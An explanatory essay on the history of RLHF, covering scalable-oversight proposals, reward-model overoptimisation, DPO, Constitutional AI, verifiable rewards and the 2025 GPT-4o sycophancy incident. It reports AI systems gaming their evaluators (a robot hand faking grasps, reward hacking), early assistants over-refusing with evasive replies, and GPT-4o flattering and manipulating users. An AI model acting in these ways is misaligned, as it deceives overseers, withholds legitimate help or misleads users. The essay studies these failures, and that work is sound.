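One failure in 2017 was closer to Christiano's long-term concern. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The judges could not see what was wrong and preferred those clips, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

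Such a fix is harder to find when a task is complicated. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said he was interested in RLHF partly because it makes its main assumption so clear, namely that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. He gave the example of an AI system that drafts a law on infrastructure. He would find it very hard to say which of two drafts was better, and working that out is much of what he would want the system's help with.

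Safety researchers proposed three ways to extend the method to such tasks, all published in 2018:

- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for copies of an AI system to answer, and the system then learns from the combined answers and helps with harder questions.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and each learns by trying to win.
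- In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained with a reward model help people evaluate the next system, which has a harder task.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as a next step from the 2017 work. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they can't perform, such as the robot's backflip. For tasks that they can't judge unaided, a second system could point out flaws in the first one's answer. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiments. A reward model, as in the 2017 method, could then learn to predict the human judge's decisions and judge most of the debates.

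The early evidence for these proposals was thin. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) showed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that amplification could learn to solve five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A program written in advance broke down the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can break down real problems.

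### A plan for alignment

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the 2017 method into a research plan and introduced recursive reward modelling. Its example is an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so other AI systems would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People could train these assistants with ordinary reward models, because each has a simpler job than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small errors by the assistants would add up to larger ones in the systems they helped to train.

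The plan assumes that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many important tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues hoped that, if both assumptions held, reward models could solve a class of safety problems, such as systems resisting being switched off or cheating when nobody is watching. People dislike such behaviour, so a good enough reward model would learn to penalise it.

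Leike and colleagues support this hope with a short argument. If any behaviour avoids all these problems, some reward function makes that behaviour the best choice, for instance one that gives reward only when the system behaves that way. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that a program can learn it from a realistic number of judgements, or that a policy trained on it will behave as intended. They acknowledge both gaps, and call the exploitation of errors in the reward model possibly "the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

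They also set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, and considered one system with one user. The question had hardly mattered in 2017, when every contractor had written instructions on what to prefer, but it would matter for a product with many users.

Physical safety is less prominent in the plan than it was in control engineering. The simulated robots of 2017 could fall over any number of times, and no barrier function or similar constraint limited their actions. Leike and colleagues recognised that a real robot might injure someone while it was still learning, and that it would need to learn about unsafe situations without entering them. They listed several possible approaches, including constraints separate from the reward, but tested none.

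The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reports Amodei's view that the results were limited to very simple environments. He thought the method could still help with tasks whose rewards are hard to quantify, such as driving, writing or technical support. Christiano was already planning to use it on language models, and hoped to have a first version of amplification working with them around the end of 2018. He and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried a small prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

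## What changed when safety teams applied it to language models?

When OpenAI's safety researchers moved the method from robots and games to text, they kept the comparisons and the reward model. But they gave each whole answer a single score, penalised the policy for drifting from an existing language model, and had to decide what to tell the people who judged the answers. Between 2019 and 2022, their aims also widened from practising how to supervise AI systems to building assistants that customers would find useful.

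### A model that learned to copy

A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Amodei and Irving, worked with GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Amplification and debate both need people and AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, so the team called its experiments "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language".

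The company Scale AI supplied the raters, who learned the task from short written instructions and examples the researchers had labelled. Each rater read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to several options. The chance of picking an option is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. If one continuation scores 2 and the others score 1, the formula gives it a 48 per cent chance of being picked.

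Two of the tasks concerned style. Raters chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive continuation of an excerpt from a book. Training took surprisingly few of these judgements, 5,000 for each task. Raters then preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for positive text and 86 per cent for descriptive text. They also preferred its positive text in 77 per cent of cases to text from a model trained to score well on an automatic detector of positive product reviews. Training on human judgements therefore worked better than training on a ready-made measure.

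Summaries were harder, although after training on 60,000 human judgements, the model produced summaries that raters preferred to ones written by people for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. These figures were misleading because the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news. Raters liked the summaries from a program that just copied the first three sentences even more.

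Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise invented information but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters may also have looked for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. Two researchers picked the same option out of four about 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the team had in mind. A better reward model would not have fixed this, because it would only have predicted the same judgements more accurately.

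Another failure came from a programming mistake that reversed the sign of the reward during training on positive text. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake changed the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural, and the penalty went on working. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. (The paper's formula for fitting the reward model is also missing a minus sign, though this is probably just a misprint.)

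### One answer, one score

The 2017 reward model scored every step, but a reward model for text scores only the finished answer. Although the policy still generates text one word at a time, the task is close to a bandit problem, in which the policy chooses one answer from an enormous number of possible answers and receives one reward.

Giving a whole answer a single score removes the assumption that a sequence's value is the sum of the values of its steps. A false last sentence can ruin an otherwise good answer, and a reward model that scores the whole answer can take that into account. However, the score doesn't show which words contributed to it, so the learning algorithm has to infer that over many attempts.

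Events after the answer don't affect the reward either. This kind of training doesn't directly reward a chatbot for changing its user's tastes over several months, as training a recommender on a year of clicks might. But it also can't penalise advice that reads well and turns out badly a week later, unless the rater foresees the result.

### Staying close to the starting model

The policy starts as a copy of a language model that already writes fluently. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to raise its scores without losing that fluency, so they trained it to maximise

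average reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here π is the policy during training, ρ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π, ρ) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

π(y) and ρ(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give answer y. The divergence is zero if the two always agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom gives.

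Suppose there are only two possible answers, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, and the starting model gives each half the time.

| How often the policy gives A | Average reward | KL divergence | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

If β is 1, the best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time, which is also how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts people would choose it. If β is 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. In general, the best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so a high score multiplies the starting probability ρ(y) instead of replacing it.

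Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue. The penalty keeps the answers varied and keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, where raters judged only style, the penalty was also part of the goal because it kept the text coherent. Without it, a model trained to write positively produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

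The penalty works well against gibberish because the starting model almost never writes it. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of 13.8 and loses 1.38 points at β = 0.1. But the starting model may write a fluent falsehood about as often as the truth, in which case the penalty does little to prevent it.

### Closer work with the raters

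The 2017 experiments had shown that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Ziegler and colleagues found that continued feedback also helped with summaries, though not with the simpler style tasks. But it made the raters hard to check. By the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers, so the team decided to collect judgements in large batches in future.

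In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. Raters could discuss difficult cases in a chat room or on video calls with the researchers. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the original.

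The researchers defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The instructions to raters listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity and matching the style. Raters agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent, so the disagreement between raters and researchers came largely from the difficulty of the task.

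The results were much better than in 2019. In 61 per cent of cases, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, was preferred 43 per cent of the time. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time after the researchers corrected for length. It also summarised news articles well without being trained on them.

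The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When raters edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that earlier work on ranking had developed the approach to reward modelling that they used, and cited Joachims's 2002 and 2005 papers on search clicks. Christiano, who led the team, had cited no such work in 2017. The citations show that the team knew of the connection by 2020, but not that the 2017 method came from search.

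"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" says its methods were motivated partly by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems with what humans want". Readers can easily spot a mistake in a summary, and it seldom does much harm, but the researchers expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They hoped to extend human feedback to tasks that people can't easily judge.

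### Following instructions

OpenAI's alignment team then turned to the company's own product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used requests that customers had typed into a test page for OpenAI's models. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the work, chosen partly for their ability to recognise sensitive content:

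1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons.
3. The policy practised on about 31,000 prompts to earn high scores from the reward model, with a KL penalty.

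Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. But it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic, and it showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

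The team now wanted models to "act in accordance with the user's intention", an aim they took from Leike's 2018 plan. They also used a newer definition of an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The model was therefore trained on different priorities from the ones they considered right. They said that teaching a model when to refuse involved difficult choices, because the same request may be harmful in one product and useful in another, and they left this for later work.

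The raters also had to guess the intentions of customers they had never met. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a few dozen contractors (mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia), the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They also raised a problem that recommender researchers already knew well, that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

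### Helpful and harmless

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave raters much more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. "Our goal is not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean," they wrote, and they mostly let raters interpret the words themselves. The raters, who included Amazon's Mechanical Turk workers, held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. About 20 of them produced most of the early data. Raters and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. Although the instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

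| | Raters | Judgements | Largest policy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers supplied by Scale AI | 5,000 for each style task, 60,000 for each kind of summary | 774 million parameters | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors trained by the researchers | 64,832 comparisons | 6.7 billion | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 175 billion | 0.02 |
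| Bai and colleagues | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | About 162,000 comparisons | 52 billion | 0.001 |

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of its two answers, and training treated the other one as better. As a result, the conversations kept getting worse, and the data contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, so the easiest way for the model to score well was to refuse. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", which explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for help, and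 advised others to have raters pick the better answer instead.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at predicting which answer was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly at predicting which was more helpful. Larger reward models trained on both kinds of data handled the conflict better.

Bai and colleagues also returned to collecting feedback at regular intervals. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and policy roughly once a week and had raters compare the new versions' answers. To check that the improvement didn't come only from having more data, they compared policies trained on two datasets of equal size, one of which included comparisons of newer models' answers. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on that dataset.

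### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the loss of performance on other tasks when a model is trained to behave better. Safety researchers worry that a high tax would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Increasing the KL penalty coefficient β worked less well, because it lowered the reward without fully restoring performance.

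Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax depended on model size. RLHF made their small models worse on standard tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did as well as before when it contained some. The researchers called this an "alignment bonus". RLHF also made large models already trained on code slightly better at programming, although adding a few good examples to the prompt of a code model without RLHF worked slightly better. The bonus is partly a matter of definition, because if being aligned includes following instructions, an aligned model will naturally do better on tests made up of instructions.

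InstructGPT's two training stages also used less than 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. A company with no interest in the safety of future AI systems could now have good commercial reasons to use the method.

Both teams were still thinking about more capable future models. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for proposals such as debate. Bai and colleagues said their initial goal was to "align AI models at present capability levels" before looking for methods that would work on stronger models, and they worried that their own models might be aligned only "on the surface".

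### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues found reward hacking when they trained several policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy too highly.

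Measuring this decline properly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a simulated teacher instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

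They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down (this β is different from the strength of the KL penalty). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, even though the proxy's score is higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for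 up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and those trained on more data withstood optimisation better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training against a proxy but did not over-optimise more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to newer methods that have no separate reward model, although a quadratic curve fits those results about as well.

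In these experiments, the KL penalty looked less useful than its inventors had hoped. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues had already set β at 0.001 and suspected that even this "might actually be wholly unnecessary". At that strength, a model that always gave an answer the starting model would give once in a million times would lose about 0.014 points.

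Fresh feedback looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in k stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, four stages would add about 1.4 points. This prediction from the formula assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next.

Like the simulated teacher in the Atari experiments, the gold model is never wrong. These experiments therefore measure how far a reward model can depart from the judgements it learned from, but not whether those judgements match what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Their method wouldn't have detected the copied summaries of 2019 either, since the raters preferred them.

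## What happened to the safety purpose once the method became standard in language-model training?

Safety became one goal among several. OpenAI's researchers had developed RLHF partly as practice for supervising AI systems that people can't easily judge, but InstructGPT showed that the method also made a better product. Far more developers then wanted to use it, and many wanted it to be simpler and cheaper. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers found ways to do without most of the human raters, the separate reward model and, for some tasks, any judgement at all. Developers still trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but they increasingly justified new techniques in terms of cost and performance.

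### Training without a reward model

Ordinary RLHF is awkward to run. Developers have to train a reward model as well as the policy, and the policy has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the same KL-penalised goal that Ziegler and colleagues had used. For any score r, the best policy under that goal gives answer y the probability

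π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here ρ is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, while Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula round, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z

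The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out. If s(y) stands for β log(π(y) / ρ(y)), the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected)))

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, except that the scores are computed from the policy's own probabilities. If 73 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest at the same policy that ordinary RLHF would reach with a reward model that scored A one point above B.

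But if all 100 people prefer A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of β. Datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, which is unanimous by default, so the penalty restrains the policy less than you would expect from the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for ordinary RLHF. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. These gains are modest, but DPO was much easier to run.

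One drawback of dropping the reward model was that researchers could no longer test the reward score before training a policy on it, because in DPO the score exists only inside the policy and changes with it.

DPO also gets no fresh feedback during training, because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. For the summaries, Rafailov and colleagues reused comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on a different model's output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that in a dueling bandit, by contrast, the judgements arrive while the system is learning. Without such feedback, Christiano and colleagues' Pong player had learned to rally forever. DPO has a similar weakness, because its loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the rejected answer's from 10 to 0.5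 per cent, the loss goes down, although 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

Developers can avoid much of this by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert advises teams to compare answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds that each included DPO. But DPO also made it easy to download someone else's comparisons and train on them once, and Rafailov and colleagues recommended it partly for that convenience.

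### Replacing raters with written principles

Five months before DPO appeared, Anthropic had removed people from a different part of the process. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human judgements of which answers were harmful. In their place, the researchers wrote about ten principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. The training works like this:

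1. A model that developers have trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke harm, such as one for help in getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The program asks the model to criticise its answer under one of the principles, picked at random, and then to rewrite it. After several rounds of this, a model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
3. That model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
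4. A reward model learns from the AI judge's choices about harmlessness and from people's choices about helpfulness. The policy then trains against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

This work had a clear safety purpose. The first motive Bai and colleagues listed was to have one AI system help supervise another, because they wanted to know how people could supervise systems that match or exceed human abilities. They also wanted to fix the evasive answers of Anthropic's earlier assistant and to change the goals of training without collecting new judgements each time. Finally, they wanted to state those goals in ten sentences that anyone could read, since nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and say what they add up to.

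Crowd workers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, at any given level of helpfulness. But the comparison slightly favours the new method, because the workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the raters who trained the older assistant had rewarded evasion. Training on judgements from human raters who had the newer instructions might have produced some of the same improvement.

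The assumptions once made about human raters also apply to the AI judge. It has to notice what matters in an answer, using abilities it learned from human writing and feedback. The data no longer records disagreement between raters, because a few researchers have settled the principles beforehand. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose these principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and say a wider group should redo them. They also warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made, and that it works only if the supervising model stays aligned.

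Later developers often adopted AI feedback to save money. Human comparisons had cost Christiano and colleagues very little in 2017, but by 2026 a small contract for professional ones cost about $500,000, according to Lambert, who says that many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes only the prompts from the dataset that Anthropic's raters had produced for helpfulness and harmlessness, and uses an open reward model to score the policy's answers. The training does not use the raters' choices, but the developers still call this stage RLHF. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) presents a "human-aligned" reward model for stories, but most of the alignment comes from other language models' votes on which story was better.

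### Checking answers instead of judging them

For mathematics and programming, developers found that they could often do without a human or AI judge. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's training takes one question at a time and has the model write 16 answers. Each answer's reward depends on whether it is correct and whether it follows the required format. The program then measures how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

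advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Training this way raised the model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, without any human examples of how to reason.

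DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for this work because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Safety researchers had worried about reward hacking as a sign of how AI systems might go wrong, but for DeepSeek it was a practical obstacle, which the company avoided by choosing tasks on which the reward is hard to exploit. This solves the problem for those tasks if the tests are good, but it leaves out the cases that had interested Christiano, in which no one can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this limitation, giving writing as an example of a task for which a reliable reward is difficult to build.

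DeepSeek brought preferences back at the end of training. The first version of the model wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because using them for longer seemed to lead to reward hacking. The preferences came from DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, which judged each pair of answers four times in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which V3 clearly favoured one answer. This final stage raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent, but raised its score on the mathematics competition by less than two points.

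### What people still compare

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF with human raters as "currently the dominant technique" for aligning language models with human values. That description is probably too simple now. Lambert and Timbers report that training recipes have changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Several developers now train separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, largely with verifiable rewards, and then train one general model to imitate them all.

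Human comparisons are still used, however. Anthropic's *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that the company employs crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that no developer of an open model has released all its human comparisons along with its method for collecting them.

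People seem to matter most where there is no right answer to check, as with long research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that a general set of grading criteria written by people predicted which of two reports readers would prefer hardly better than chance. Criteria written separately for each question, by a model trained on human comparisons, did substantially better. Companies also now sell comparisons as a way to test finished models. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public website for comparing chatbots, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of selling such tests to other companies.

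### How the stated reasons changed

Researchers use a paper's introduction to explain why their work matters. The five papers below were chosen because each introduced a technique or training recipe that many others then adopted, but they are too few to represent the whole field.

| Paper | Main reasons in the introduction | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Goals that nobody can write down; the cost of human feedback | A worry that AI systems' objectives could diverge from human values |
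| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Models that do what their users intend | Part of the goal, as honesty and harmlessness |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Supervising very capable AI; fewer evasive answers; readable goals; faster changes | The main purpose |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Simpler, cheaper and more stable training | Passing mentions |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | Better reasoning with less human labelling | None, beyond a mention of human preferences |

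The trend is fairly clear, but it is weak evidence of what the researchers privately thought. Rafailov and colleagues were solving a technical problem, and a team that reduces the compute needed for alignment training may care a good deal about alignment. DeepSeek's paper has a separate statement on ethics and safety. But researchers no longer needed a safety argument to justify the work, because the field already agreed that it was useful.

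Accounts of the method's history have also become simpler. In his RLHF Book, Lambert says the core idea that started the field was to ask whether preference signals alone could guide a system to solve hard problems. In his introductory talk, he gives the reason that many goals are easy to judge but hard to write down. Both points are true of the 2017 paper, but they leave out Christiano's main motive, to prepare for systems that people can't judge unaided. Lambert does mention the alignment community elsewhere in the course, and in his lecture on preferences he says that RLHF's motivation, to align models with human preferences, "has drifted from its practice", which is to make models effective.

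User satisfaction was also becoming a reason to train on preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies would want to train on their own customers' ratings because the ratings are free, satisfied customers use the product more, and a model could adapt to each person's tastes. Builders of recommender systems had used clicks for much the same reasons.

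### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested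 it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while users' ratings give the frank answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. A model trained on the primary signal alone learns to be frank. If the primary signal's scores stay the same but the ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the frank answer earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points and the flattering one earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the model learns to flatter.

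OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven main cause.

The company's tests before the release are just as revealing:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none that the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
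- Safety tests looked mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.

The user trials had little chance of catching the problem because they favoured a model that pleases people, just as the new reward signal had. They relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The only warning came from people who were instead asking whether the model behaved as it should.

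OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, has some sympathy for developers in this position, since strange behaviour is hard to pin down and relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". But the company had known about the danger for some time and had not yet created a test for it that could stop a release. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged flattery.

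Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block its launch, even when the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also acknowledged that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had not made this use a main focus of its safety work.

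The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that feels good today and turns out badly next week. But training a model directly on satisfaction over many months would bring back the incentive to change users so that they are easier to satisfy, which Carroll and colleagues had studied in recommenders.

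### Models that learn whom to manipulate

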